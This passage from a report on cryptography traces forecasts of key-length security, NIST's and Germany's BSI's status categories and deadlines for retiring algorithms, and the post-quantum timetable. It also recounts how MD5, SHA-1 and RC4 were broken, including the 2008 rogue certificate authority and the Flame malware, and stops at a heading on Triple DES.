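Mathematicians call this growth sub-exponential. Adding a bit to an RSA key multiplies the work of factoring it by far less than two, and that multiplier shrinks as the key gets longer. According to the formula, doubling an RSA key from 512 to 1024 bits makes factoring about 7 million times harder, roughly the same gain as adding 23 bits to a cipher's key.

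Lenstra and Verheul also expected factoring methods to improve. Over the previous 25 years, more than a dozen improvements in method had together helped about as much as faster hardware. Lenstra and Verheul therefore assumed that the work needed to factor a given number would continue to halve every 18 months. RSA keys thus have to offset 1.43 doublings a year in attackers' effective computing power, almost twice as many as cipher keys. Applied to the 512-bit number that researchers factored in 1999, this rate gives the following minimum lengths.

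| Year | Symmetric cipher | RSA | Elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70 bits | 952 bits | 132 bits |
| 2026 | 90 bits | 2,236 bits | 170 to 205 bits |
| 2050 | 109 bits | 4,047 bits | 206 to 272 bits |

The best published attack on a well-chosen elliptic curve takes a number of steps close to the square root of the number of possible private keys, so an elliptic-curve key needs roughly twice as many bits as a cipher key to be equally secure. The lower figures assume that nobody improves this attack, and the higher ones assume that it improves at the same rate as factoring methods.

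Making a key longer than necessary slows RSA more than it slows a symmetric cipher. Lenstra and Verheul calculated that RSA keys meant to last until 2040 would be about three times as long as the 1024-bit keys then in common use, and between 9 and 27 times slower to use. Faster processors would make up for this in ordinary computers, but perhaps not in smartcards, which have little power or bandwidth.

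### American and German minimum lengths

NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* separates the comparison of algorithms from the choice of a date. It lists the key lengths at which different algorithms take about the same work to break with the methods known when it was published.

| Security strength | Symmetric cipher | RSA | Elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | Triple DES with three keys | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits |
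| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384–511 bits |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more |

Doubling security strength from 128 to 256 bits requires a symmetric key twice as long but an RSA key five times as long. If a bank uses a 2048-bit RSA key to deliver an AES-128 key, its customer gets at most the RSA key's 112 bits of protection. NIST accepts 112 bits through 2030 and requires at least 128 from 2031.

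NIST's figures look far more favourable to RSA than those of Lenstra and Verheul, who match a 2,236-bit RSA key in 2026 with a 90-bit cipher key. Most of the difference comes from their forecast that factoring methods would improve. By 2026, the rate of improvement they assumed would have reduced the strength of every RSA key by 18 bits.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, raised its minimum earlier than NIST. GnuPG's *BSI Guidelines* gives the BSI's 2015 target as 100 bits for new systems that would stay in use until the end of 2021. The change log in the BSI's *Kryptographische Verfahren* (2023) shows that the 2017 edition raised the target to 120 bits for the period after 2022 and lengthened the recommended RSA keys to match. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists the minimums for 2023 to 2026 as 128 bits for ciphers, 3,000 for RSA and 250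 for elliptic curves. The BSI still accepted 2,000-bit RSA keys during 2023 as a transitional measure, so a 2048-bit RSA key fell below the German minimum in 2024, seven years before NIST's minimum rises above it.

The BSI no longer treats longer RSA keys as a lasting solution. *Developments in PQC*, Fraunhofer AISEC's comparison of national plans, reports that from 2032 the BSI will recommend older key-agreement methods only in a hybrid with a post-quantum algorithm, and that from 2036 it will apply the same rule to signatures. For highly sensitive data, the BSI wants the change by the end of 2030, according to the trade magazine MyBusinessFuture (2026).

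### Forecasts and factoring records

RSA has the longest public record for checking such forecasts, because researchers have been factoring ever larger numbers since the 1970s. In 1977 RSA's inventors published a 129-digit number, later called RSA-129, as a challenge. In the first well-known forecast, Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, but volunteers working over the internet factored RSA-129 in 1994.

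Faster hardware explains very little of the error in Rivest's estimate. Lenstra and Verheul put the factoring at no more than 5,000 MIPS years, where one MIPS year is the computation that a VAX 11/780, a computer released in 1977, performs in a year. Using the methods of 1994, that computer would therefore have needed about 5,000 years, one 8-trillionth of Rivest's figure. The difference comes from better mathematics and from how little anyone had studied fast factoring when Rivest made the estimate.

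Researchers kept finding new methods for the rest of the decade. In August 1999 they factored a 512-bit RSA number with less than 10,000 MIPS years of work. It should have been about 30 times as hard as RSA-129 according to the formula for L(n), but it took at most twice the work, partly because the number field sieve had replaced an older method. That is a reduction by a factor of about 15 in five years, slightly more than the 12 that Lenstra and Verheul's rate implies. Lenstra and Verheul also checked their table against RSA-129 and a 100-digit number factored in 1988, and found that starting from either would hardly have changed it.

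The rates of progress that Lenstra and Verheul assumed matched factoring records less well after 1999. Their assumptions imply dates for factoring particular numbers, although they did not forecast these dates themselves. If computing, budgets and methods had all improved at the assumed rates after the 512-bit record, researchers would have factored a 768-bit number in 2008, an 829-bit number in 2010 and a 1024-bit number in 2015. An international team factored the 768-bit number RSA-768 in December 2009, close to the implied date. Researchers did not factor the 829-bit number RSA-250 until February 2020, and no one had publicly factored a 1024-bit RSA key by the end of 2015.

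Slower progress in factoring methods explains much of the delay. RSA-768 took about 2,000 years of computing on a single processor core, and RSA-250 took about 2,700. By the formula, RSA-250 is about six times as hard to factor as RSA-768, so better methods and better cores together reduced computing time by a factor of only about 4.5 in ten years. Lenstra and Verheul's assumption implied a factor of 110 from better methods alone. Researchers continued to refine the number field sieve but published no method that replaced it.

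The record would also have been higher if the researchers had used more computing. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that attackers would use all the extra computing that falling prices and larger budgets allowed, but the team that factored RSA-250 used only about a third more core-years than the earlier team. An intelligence agency could have used far more, so these records are better evidence of progress in methods than of the largest key that anyone could break. Lenstra and Verheul refused to infer that 1024-bit keys would be safe for a long time just because the 512-bit record came late.

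The error in the 1977 estimate could have led someone to choose an RSA key that volunteers broke within 17 years, while the error in the 2001 table only made keys slower than necessary. Lenstra and Verheul meant to err on the side of caution and generally chose figures that made attacks look easier than they were. But cautious figures in a table can only protect against gradual progress.

### Estimates for quantum computers

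Lenstra and Verheul left quantum computers out of their model because it was unclear whether anyone could build them. Longer RSA keys would give little protection against a large quantum computer, because the work required for the known quantum attack grows roughly as the cube of the key length. Moving from a 2,048-bit to a 15,360-bit RSA key would give a quantum computer only about 400 times as much work, whereas it would give an ordinary computer 2^144 times as much by NIST's figures.

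NIST has changed how it states strength, partly for this reason. The December 2025 draft revision of its recommendation assigns each post-quantum algorithm to one of five categories instead of giving its strength in bits. An algorithm in category 1 must be at least as hard to break as AES-128 is by key search, whether the attacker has a classical or a quantum computer. The smallest version of ML-KEM is in category 1. RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms do not qualify for any category at any key length.

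Forecasters have to estimate how large a quantum computer would need to be to break RSA, and when somebody will build it. They measure its size in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so the machine has to combine many of them to make one reliable qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a computer with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney estimated that a computer with fewer than a million could do it in less than a week.

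Gidney made the same assumptions about the hardware in both estimates, including one error in every thousand operations, so the reduction came entirely from better methods. The newer design does much of the arithmetic approximately, packs idle qubits more densely and needs less space to prepare the special quantum states that some operations consume. It also takes longer to run. The total effort has hardly changed, since twenty million qubits for eight hours and a million qubits for a week both come to about 160 million qubit-hours. But an attacker who can wait a week needs a machine one-twentieth the size, and size is the main obstacle to building one.

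The number of qubits required fell by a factor of at least 20 in about six years, or by half about every 17 months. That is close to the rate Lenstra and Verheul assumed for factoring on ordinary computers, where progress later slowed. Two estimates are too few to show whether progress will slow here too. A planner who tracks only the growth in the size of quantum computers would miss half of the forecast, because the size needed for an attack is also falling.

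Governments set some of their current dates before the estimate fell. NIST's draft timetable for replacing RSA and elliptic curves dates from November 2024, six months before Gidney's lower estimate (Regenscheid, 2026). The United States and the United Kingdom aim to finish the replacement by 2035. Google has since moved its date to 2029.

A deadline for retiring an algorithm can fall years before the algorithm is expected to be broken. A timeline by FBK, an Italian research institute, cites a 2025 BSI study and tentatively places the first quantum computer able to break current public-key cryptography around 2040, but the BSI wants to stop relying on older key agreement alone after 2031. If the forecast is right, an eavesdropper who records a session at the end of 2031 could read it about eight years later. Even the German deadline would then be too late for the bank's records that must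 stay secret until 2046.

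## The status categories NIST gives to ageing algorithms

Besides a forecast of when an algorithm may fail, its users need guidance on what to do in the meantime. A bank, for example, still has to read archives that it encrypted years ago with older algorithms, and it cannot replace all its equipment in a day. NIST addresses both problems in Special Publication 800-131A, which gives each combination of algorithm, key length and use a status, often with the date when that status will change.

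### Five statuses

*Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011) introduced the categories in January 2011. NIST revised it in 2015 and 2019 and issued a draft of the next revision in October 2024.

| Status | Definition |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Safe to use, with no security risk currently known |
| Deprecated | Allowed for applying protection, but the user must accept some risk |
| Restricted | Deprecated, and allowed only under additional conditions |
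| Legacy use | Allowed for processing data that is already protected |
| Disallowed | No longer allowed for applying protection |

The first four definitions date from the 2011 edition, whose tables also used "disallowed" without defining it. The definition of "disallowed" above comes from *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019), which also dropped the term "restricted".

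The draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) changes the meaning of "acceptable". It drops the statement that no risk is known and defines an acceptable algorithm as one that NIST has approved for use under its guidance. A newly published attack could immediately make the old definition false, whereas the new one stays true until NIST changes the algorithm's status. However, the new definition gives a buyer less information about security.

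Under all three texts, the risk of using a deprecated algorithm grows with time, and a user who finds the risk too high must treat the algorithm as disallowed. An algorithm can skip the intermediate stages. NIST listed Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, as acceptable in 2011, then disallowed it in the 2015 edition after press reports that the NSA had built a back door into it.

### Protecting new data and reading old data

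NIST gives separate statuses to applying protection, such as encrypting a file or signing a contract, and to processing data that is already protected, such as decrypting the file or checking the signature. It does so because banning encryption with a weak cipher prevents harm, while banning decryption does not. If a thief has copied a bank's encrypted archive, for example, a ban on decryption would only stop the bank from reading it, since the thief can still attack the old cipher.

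Whether the archive is still secret depends on where the encrypted files have been. Barker and Roginsky advised users in 2011 to consider that an adversary may have recorded anything sent over the internet. Files that never left secure storage may still be confidential, but the bank must encrypt them again with a stronger algorithm, or add a second layer of encryption, before sending them anywhere.

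Checking an old signature carries a different risk, because somebody will act on the result, and a forger can backdate a mortgage contract to when the scheme was still acceptable. The 2024 draft therefore advises that, in most cases, software should not trust a signature checked under legacy use without displaying a warning. The bank might make an exception if it has reliable records of the signature, such as local logs, from before the scheme's status changed.

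Legacy use also has a minimum key length. In 2019 NIST still allowed agencies to check old RSA signatures made with 1024-bit keys, but it considered the risk unacceptable for keys shorter than any it had ever approved.

The draft also makes the timing more lenient. In 2011 and 2019, NIST generally moved decryption and signature checking to legacy use as soon as it deprecated an algorithm for new data. Under the draft, both operations stay acceptable until NIST disallows the algorithm for new data.

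### Triple DES and SHA-1 in the tables

Two retirements show how the statuses work in practice.

| Algorithm and use | 2011 edition | 2019 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Two-key Triple DES, encrypting | Acceptable through 2010, restricted through 2015, then disallowed | Disallowed |
| Two-key Triple DES, decrypting | Acceptable through 2010, then legacy use | Legacy use |
| Three-key Triple DES, encrypting | Acceptable | Deprecated through 2023, then disallowed |
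| Three-key Triple DES, decrypting | Acceptable | Legacy use |
| SHA-1, signing | Acceptable through 2010, deprecated through 2013, then disallowed | Disallowed, with a few exceptions |
| SHA-1, checking signatures | Acceptable through 2010, then legacy use | Legacy use |
| SHA-1, other uses | Acceptable | Acceptable if collisions do not matter |

Triple DES applies the old DES cipher three times, with either two or three different keys. The strength of the two-key version depends on how much data the attacker has. If the attacker knows 2^n blocks in both original and encrypted form, the best attack known in 2011 left a strength of

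120 − n bits.

NIST rated two-key Triple DES at 80 bits of strength, assuming an attacker had 2^40 known blocks. From 2011 to 2015, NIST restricted users to 2^20 blocks per key, or about 8 megabytes. This limited how many blocks an attacker could collect, which raised the strength to 100 bits without changing the cipher's design. Users could still decrypt old files after 2010, but only as legacy use.

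Three-key Triple DES had no end date in 2011. NIST deprecated it in 2019, although its 112-bit rating still met the federal minimum, because of a weakness that the rating did not capture. Triple DES encrypts data in short blocks, and researchers had shown how to exploit this when one key encrypts a great deal of data. New applications could no longer use the three-key version, and existing ones could encrypt no more than 2^20 blocks with one set of keys. These conditions would have counted as restrictions in 2011, but NIST had stopped using that term by 2019. NIST has disallowed encryption with three keys since the start of 2024 but still allows decryption as legacy use.

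SHA-1 had three statuses in 2019, depending on how it was used. Agencies could not use it to create signatures, except where NIST's guidance for a particular protocol allowed it. They could still check old signatures, which counted as legacy use. They could also keep using it where security does not depend on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. One example is HMAC, which combines a hash function with a secret key to detect changes to a message. An attacker who does not know the key gains little from finding a collision.

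The 2011 row for signing is harder to defend. Barker and Roginsky acknowledged that researchers had reported attacks on SHA-1, but treated its strength as 80 bits "for the purpose of discussion". Published attacks had already reduced the estimated work to about 2^63 operations. NIST let agencies sign with SHA-1 at their own risk until the end of 2013, even though it no longer had the strength assumed in the table. It did warn them to avoid SHA-1 as far as possible when signing certificates, where a forgery would do the most damage.

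### How the deadlines moved

NIST announced in 2005 that it would raise the minimum strength from 80 to 112 bits by the end of 2010. Research at the time suggested that 1024-bit RSA keys would be broken or in serious danger by then. The 2011 edition relaxed the deadline the month after it passed, but not in the same way for every algorithm with a nominal strength of 80 bits.

| Algorithm and use | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 | From 2016 |
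|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack, encrypting | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| RSA with a 1024-bit key, signing | Deprecated | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| SHA-1, signing | Deprecated | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Two-key Triple DES, encrypting | Restricted | Restricted | Disallowed |

Barker and Roginsky gave two reasons for extending the use of 1024-bit keys. First, researchers did not factor a 768-bit number until December 2009, and they estimated that a 1024-bit number would be a thousand times harder. NIST concluded that another six or seven years would probably pass before anyone could realistically factor one. Second, some widely used protocols still required 1024-bit keys.

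The extension was reasonable for RSA on the evidence and caused no known harm, since nobody had publicly factored a 1024-bit RSA key even by the end of 2015. SHA-1 received the same three years, but slow progress in factoring is no evidence about SHA-1's security. NIST asked users to assess the risk of using SHA-1 themselves, while warning that attackers would quite likely be able to produce collisions in the foreseeable future.

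Other deadlines moved more than once. In 2011 NIST deprecated key-agreement methods that did not follow its specifications, but set no end date for those with longer keys. The 2015 edition disallowed them after 2017, and the 2019 edition moved the date to the end of 2020. NIST set a deadline of the end of 2023 for PKCS #1 version 1.5, an old format for encrypting keys with RSA.

### Validation and federal purchasing

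US federal agencies must follow these categories, and other organisations may choose to. The categories affect manufacturers mainly through FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that carries out encryption and signing. Independent laboratories test the modules, and a programme run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validates them. Agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive unclassified information with cryptography, so a manufacturer that relies on a disallowed algorithm risks losing its federal customers.

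Barker and Roginsky noted in 2011 that validation tests do not cover some requirements. Whoever installs and configures the product is responsible for meeting those, so an agency can buy a validated module and still set it up badly.

NIST's rules do not cover national security systems, such as those that handle classified information. The NSA sets their requirements in a list of algorithms called CNSA 2.0. From 1 January 2027, new equipment bought for these systems must support the post-quantum algorithms on that list, unless the NSA makes an exception. A purchasing deadline can come years before a ban on use, which matters because equipment bought in 2027 may still be running in 2035.

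### The draft of 2024

For several years, NIST planned to raise the minimum strength from 112 to 128 bits at the start of 2031. The draft keeps that date for ciphers and for the collision resistance of hash functions, and it retires several older methods:

- SHA-1 and hash functions with 224-bit outputs are deprecated through 2030 and then disallowed for applying protection. A 224-bit hash has at most 112 bits of strength against collisions.
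- DSA, an older signature algorithm, is disallowed for signing at every key length. Checking old DSA signatures becomes legacy use.
- ECB mode is disallowed for encrypting secret data. It encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of plaintext produce identical blocks of ciphertext and reveal patterns in the data.

NIST asked reviewers whether the 2030 date for 224-bit hash functions would be too burdensome, so even that date was open to negotiation.

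For RSA and elliptic curves, the draft replaces the planned ban on 112-bit strength with deprecation after 2030. Agencies would otherwise have had to move to longer keys and then, a few years later, to post-quantum algorithms. Barker and Roginsky preferred a single change, since 112-bit public-key algorithms did not seem in imminent danger. They wrote that NIST would require 128-bit strength if attacks on the shorter keys became viable.

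The draft was still not final in mid-2026, more than a year after its comment period closed. At that time, Encryption Consulting, a security consultancy, listed the 2019 edition as current.

### The timetable for RSA and elliptic curves

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as IR 8547 on 27 October 2026, describes how and when agencies should replace the public-key algorithms that a quantum computer could break. RSA and elliptic curves become deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035. The five years in between are meant to give lower-risk systems and older technology more time, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

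The draft of November 2024 had treated longer keys more generously. A copy of its signature table from NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry, shows that the draft would have deprecated only algorithms with 112 bits of strength, such as RSA with a 2048-bit key, after 2030. Algorithms with 128 bits or more would have had no deprecated stage before the ban after 2035. Moody (2024) announced the draft on a public mailing list in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, and a subscriber named Mike Gardiner objected. He found it odd to treat an algorithm as acceptable until a few months before its ban, and suggested deprecating all the algorithms in 2030 or 2033.

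The final report deprecates every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Ivezic adds that NIST has confirmed a route to FIPS 140 validation for hybrid key exchange. The final version suits the threat better because longer RSA keys give little protection against a quantum computer.

The government has set earlier dates for the most sensitive systems. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) is an executive order of 22 June, numbered 14412 in the Federal Register but 14409 in another White House copy and some press reports. It directed the Office of Management and Budget to issue guidance with two deadlines, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, gives the deadlines for high-value assets and high-impact systems as the end of 2030 for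 key establishment and the end of 2031 for signatures.

| Systems | Key establishment | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| National security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027 | New purchases from 1 January 2027 |
| High-value assets and high-impact systems | Post-quantum by 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum by 31 December 2031 |
| Other federal systems | Older algorithms deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Older algorithms deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

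Key establishment comes first because attackers could record encrypted sessions now and decrypt them later. In the sensitive systems, an agency will have no deprecated period for exchanging keys with RSA alone, and a deprecated period of only one year for signing with it alone.

Earlier federal deadlines mostly moved back, but this order brought dates forward from the general target of 2035, and agencies may struggle to meet the new dates. NIST has observed that past transitions took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). It published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, a little over six years before the deadline for key establishment. NIST wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin". According to EconoTimes, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported on 6 October 2026 that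 none of 24 agencies had fully addressed three preparatory practices. It found gaps in their expertise, inventories, funding processes and testing plans.

### Is "deprecated" a warning or a permission?

An organisation with other spending priorities can easily read "deprecated" as "allowed". Encryption Consulting tells clients the word means discouraged but still technically permitted, with restrictions, and NIST's definition does permit the use. Few users can judge the risk they are accepting. A bank's IT department, for example, has no good way to estimate when somebody will factor its RSA key.

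The person who accepts the risk may also not be the one harmed. If the bank signs contracts with a deprecated algorithm, a customer who relies on the signature could lose money without having heard of the algorithm. The 2024 draft is stricter than the 2011 edition because it requires the data owner, here the bank, to examine the risk before deciding to use a deprecated algorithm, but the bank still makes the decision.

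Dustin Moody, who heads NIST's post-quantum project, defends the distinction in remarks quoted by Coker, saying that organisations can plan better if they know whether an algorithm will be disallowed after a certain date or allowed at the user's own risk. The events of 2011 support him, because with only two statuses NIST would have had to either ban 1024-bit RSA keys while common protocols still required them or continue to call them safe.

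Deprecation has worked better when NIST set a firm end date from the start. NIST deprecated three-key Triple DES in 2019, scheduled a ban for after 2023, and kept to that schedule. Key-agreement methods that did not follow NIST's specifications stayed deprecated for ten years, partly because NIST at first set no date for banning those with longer keys. RSA and elliptic curves now have an end date, but agencies may use them in lower-risk systems until the end of 2035, and eavesdroppers can keep recording what those systems send until then.

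## How MD5, SHA-1, RC4 and Triple DES were broken and withdrawn

The timetable for RSA and elliptic curves will protect people only if organisations replace these algorithms before anyone can break them. Organisations have a poor record of replacing algorithms in time, as MD5, SHA-1, RC4 and Triple DES each stayed in use for more than a decade after researchers first published a warning about it.

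### MD5: eleven years from the first flaw to a collision

Ronald Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. It splits a message into 512-bit blocks and keeps a 128-bit state, which always starts at the same value. A compression function combines the state with each block in turn to give a new state, and the state after the last block is the hash.

In 1993 den Boer and Bosselaers found a way to make two different states and one message block produce the same new state, which took about four minutes on a PC of the time (*Collisions for the compression function of MD5*, 1994). An attacker could not use this against MD5 itself, because every message starts from the same state. Hans Dobbertin came closer in 1996, when he took about ten hours on a PC to find two different blocks that turn one state into the same new state, though he could not yet do this from MD5's fixed starting state.

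RSA Data Security, the company for which Rivest had developed MD5, responded within months. In *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5*, Robshaw (1996) told the company's customers to expect collisions for the whole function and not to use MD5 in new products that depend on collision resistance. He said existing products could probably change "in coordination with the vendor's normal product release cycle". Old signatures were not at risk, because a forger would have to match the hash of an already signed message, which is much harder than finding any two messages that collide.

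Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented collisions for the full MD5 function in August 2004. Nobody had published even a theoretical attack on it before. A project searching for a collision by brute force then shut down. Within four years, an ordinary PC could produce a collision in seconds.

### Why an ordinary collision rarely forges a certificate

Many CAs kept signing with MD5 after 2004, partly because Wang's collisions did not seem to threaten certificates. A certificate contains, in this order, a serial number, the CA's name, its validity period, the owner's name, the owner's public key and some extra fields, one of which indicates whether the owner may act as a CA. The CA hashes all of this and signs the hash.

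An ordinary collision consists of two strings, C and C′, that take MD5 from the same state to the same state. For any beginning P and any ending S,

MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P ‖ C′ ‖ S),

where ‖ joins strings together. Both messages need the same beginning, because different beginnings would normally lead to different states. The attacker also has little control over C and C′, which look random. In a certificate, the natural place to hide random-looking data is the public key, but the owner's name comes earlier and is therefore part of P. An attacker who gets a certificate for their own website ends up with a second certificate for the same website, which is of little use.

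In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings, P and P′, and then finds strings that make the messages collide:

MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S).

The two beginnings, P and P′, lead to unrelated states. The attacker tries a huge number of short additions to each until the difference between the states has a special form, then adds a few blocks that cancel this difference piece by piece. This lets the attacker put their own website's name in P and the bank's name in P′. The CA checks that the attacker controls the website named in P and signs that certificate. Both certificates have the same hash, so the attacker can copy the signature onto the one that names the bank.

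Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published the first chosen-prefix collision for MD5 in 2007, in *Chosen-prefix Collisions for MD5 and Colliding X.509 Certificates for Different Identities*. They put the expected work at 2^50 MD5 computations, compared with 2^64 for brute force. Their example took six months and used up to 1,200 machines. They signed the two certificates with a CA they had set up themselves, and conceded that they had not found a truly convincing attack. In a certificate, the serial number and validity dates come before the public key, so an attacker would have to predict the values a real CA would use.

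### The rogue certificate authority of 2008

A team that included all three then looked for a CA whose certificates were predictable. For *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) collected about 30,000 certificates from CAs that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 used MD5, and 97 per cent of those came from RapidSSL. RapidSSL's automated system numbered certificates in sequence and issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the last button.

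The team worked at weekends, when RapidSSL had fewer customers:

1. On Thursday night they bought a certificate to learn the current serial number, and picked a number about 1,000 higher that the CA would almost reach by Sunday night.
2. They computed a collision for certificates with that number and a chosen time of issue. The main search took 18 hours on a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.
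3. On Sunday they bought certificates until the counter stood just below their number, and sent the prepared request six seconds before the chosen time.

The team's attempts failed on the first three weekends because the CA signed a second too late or another customer took the serial number. The team succeeded on the fourth weekend, having spent $657 on certificates in all.

The team had made the second certificate a CA certificate, which would have let them issue certificates for any HTTPS website and impersonate it, even if the site's own certificate used a stronger hash function. The field that makes a certificate's owner a CA normally comes after the public key, but everything after the collision has to be identical in both certificates. The team therefore placed the rogue CA's key and this field before the collision, and hid the rest of the genuine certificate in a comment in the rogue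 certificate, which browsers ignored. To prevent misuse, they gave the rogue certificate validity dates in August 2004, so browsers would reject it as expired.

The team announced the result on 30 December 2008. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates the same day and promised to finish removing it from its other website certificates by the end of January. Alternatives had long been available, and the speed of the change suggests that technical difficulty was not the main reason for the delay. Other organisations took longer to update their rules. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree common requirements, ruled out MD5 in 2011. The IETF revised its advice the same year in Turner and Chen (2011), *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*.

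### Flame

In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It could intercept a computer's request to Windows Update and answer with a copy of itself, disguised as an update with a valid Microsoft signature.

Microsoft had been moving its new signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008. But Fillinger and Stevens (2015), in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, explain that the company overlooked a service that issued licences for remote access to Windows servers and still signed with MD5. Windows also still accepted MD5 signatures so that old software would keep working. On Windows Vista and earlier, a certificate from the licensing service was enough to sign a false update. To get later versions to accept one, the attackers behind Flame needed a chosen-prefix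 collision.

Stevens at first assumed that the attackers had used his own published method, but he found a variant unknown to public research. He said at the time that it had "required world-class cryptanalysis", according to CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked. In a later reconstruction, Fillinger and Stevens estimate that each collision took about 2^49.3 MD5 computations, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. A method published in 2009 needed about 27 times less work, and anyone could download the software for it. The attackers were skilled, but nothing in the reconstruction suggests that their techniques were better than the public ones. They succeeded because one forgotten service still used MD5 eight years after the first collision.

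### SHA-1: from 2^69 operations to $11,000

Robshaw had recommended SHA-1 as the general replacement for MD5. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) showed how to find a SHA-1 collision in fewer than 2^69 operations instead of 2^80. The attack needed too much computation to run, so other researchers tested its ideas on shortened versions of the 80-step SHA-1. They found real collisions for 64 steps with 2^35 operations, for 70 steps with 2^44, for 73 steps with 2^50.7 and, by 2011, for 75 steps with 2^57.7.

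The price of a collision for the full function was also falling. The table combines forecasts and later results.

| Date of estimate | Price of an ordinary SHA-1 collision |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $700,000 in 2015, falling to $173,000 in 2018 |
| 2015 | $75,000 to $120,000 |
| 2017 | $110,000 to $560,000 for the second and costlier phase |
| 2020 | $11,000 |

Schneier based the 2012 forecast on the best attack then known and the expected fall in computing prices. Extending the forecast at the same rate gives about $68,000 for 2020. The actual figure was one-sixth of that, largely because researchers also improved the attack.

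The first public SHA-1 collision, known as SHAttered, came in February 2017. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) describe the two-phase computation in *The first collision for full SHA-1*. The first phase found a pair of message blocks that left only a small difference between the two internal hash states, and took about 6,500 years of processor time. The second found a pair that removed the difference, and took about 100 years of graphics processor (GPU) time. Google ran both phases on many machines at once. Together they took the equivalent of about 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, and brute force would need over 100,000 times as many.

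An ordinary collision was enough to produce two PDF documents that look completely different but have the same hash. Both files contain both sets of images, and the colliding blocks determine which set the reader sees. A certificate has no comparable way to switch between two owners' names.

In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* presented the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. They rented 900 gaming GPUs for two months and paid $75,000, some of which they wasted while adjusting the attack. They estimated that repeating it would cost $45,000. They used the collision to attack PGP, an email encryption system whose users sign each other's keys to confirm who owns them. They made one key with the attacker's name and another with the victim's, so that a signature on the first was also valid for the second. An older branch of GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, still signed keys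 with SHA-1 by default, and the newer branch accepted those signatures until they reported the problem.

"SHA-1 is a Shambles" gives three reasons why SHA-1 lasted so long: it took more than a decade to compute a collision, ordinary collisions are hard to use against a protocol, and replacing a hash function is expensive. The first reason stopped applying in 2017, when a collision was computed, and the second in 2020, when the paper presented a chosen-prefix collision, which is easier to use in an attack. Browsers had begun to reject SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, so the 2020 result came too late to threaten most websites, but many other programs still accepted SHA-1 signatures.

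In December 2022 NIST announced that it would end the remaining uses of SHA-1 by 31 December 2030. That date is 25 years after the first attack and almost 14 years after the first collision.

### RC4: a bias that reveals repeated text

RC4 is a stream cipher. It turns a key into a long sequence of bytes, called the keystream, and XORs each byte with one byte of the message. Rivest designed it in 1987, and the design was secret until someone published it anonymously in 1994. An ideal keystream would be indistinguishable from random bytes, so each of the 256 possible values would be equally likely at every position.

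In 2001 Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that the second byte of RC4's keystream is zero about once in 128 keys, twice as often as it should be. XOR with zero changes nothing, so in those cases the second byte of the ciphertext is the second byte of the message. If someone sends the same message 65,536 times, each time under a new key, the true value of the second byte will appear in that position of the ciphertexts about 512 times, and every other value about 255 times. An eavesdropper can read the byte by picking the most frequent value, without learning any of the keys.

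This bias did no harm in TLS, because the first bytes TLS encrypts belong to a message that changes with every connection. Also in 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir found a way to recover the key of WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, which used RC4 with closely related keys. The attack did not work against TLS, which derives unrelated keys for its connections, so websites continued to use RC4.

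RC4's use grew after 2011, when researchers demonstrated BEAST, an attack on the way older versions of TLS used block ciphers such as AES. RC4 was not vulnerable to BEAST, so many experts advised websites to switch to it. By early 2013 it protected about half of all TLS traffic.

In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan, Daniel Bernstein and three colleagues measured the biases at each of the first 256 positions of the RC4 keystream. The team showed in experiments that an eavesdropper could use these biases to recover a piece of text after seeing it encrypted many millions of times. Web browsers make the attack easier because they send a cookie, the small secret that keeps a user logged in, with every request to a site, and a malicious web page can make a visitor's browser send the requests.

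The IETF banned RC4 from TLS in February 2015. In July, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published a faster attack, which recovered a cookie 94 per cent of the time from about 1.2 billion encrypted requests, a number a browser could generate in 75 hours. In September, browser makers announced that they would disable RC4 early in 2016.

### Triple DES: collisions between short blocks

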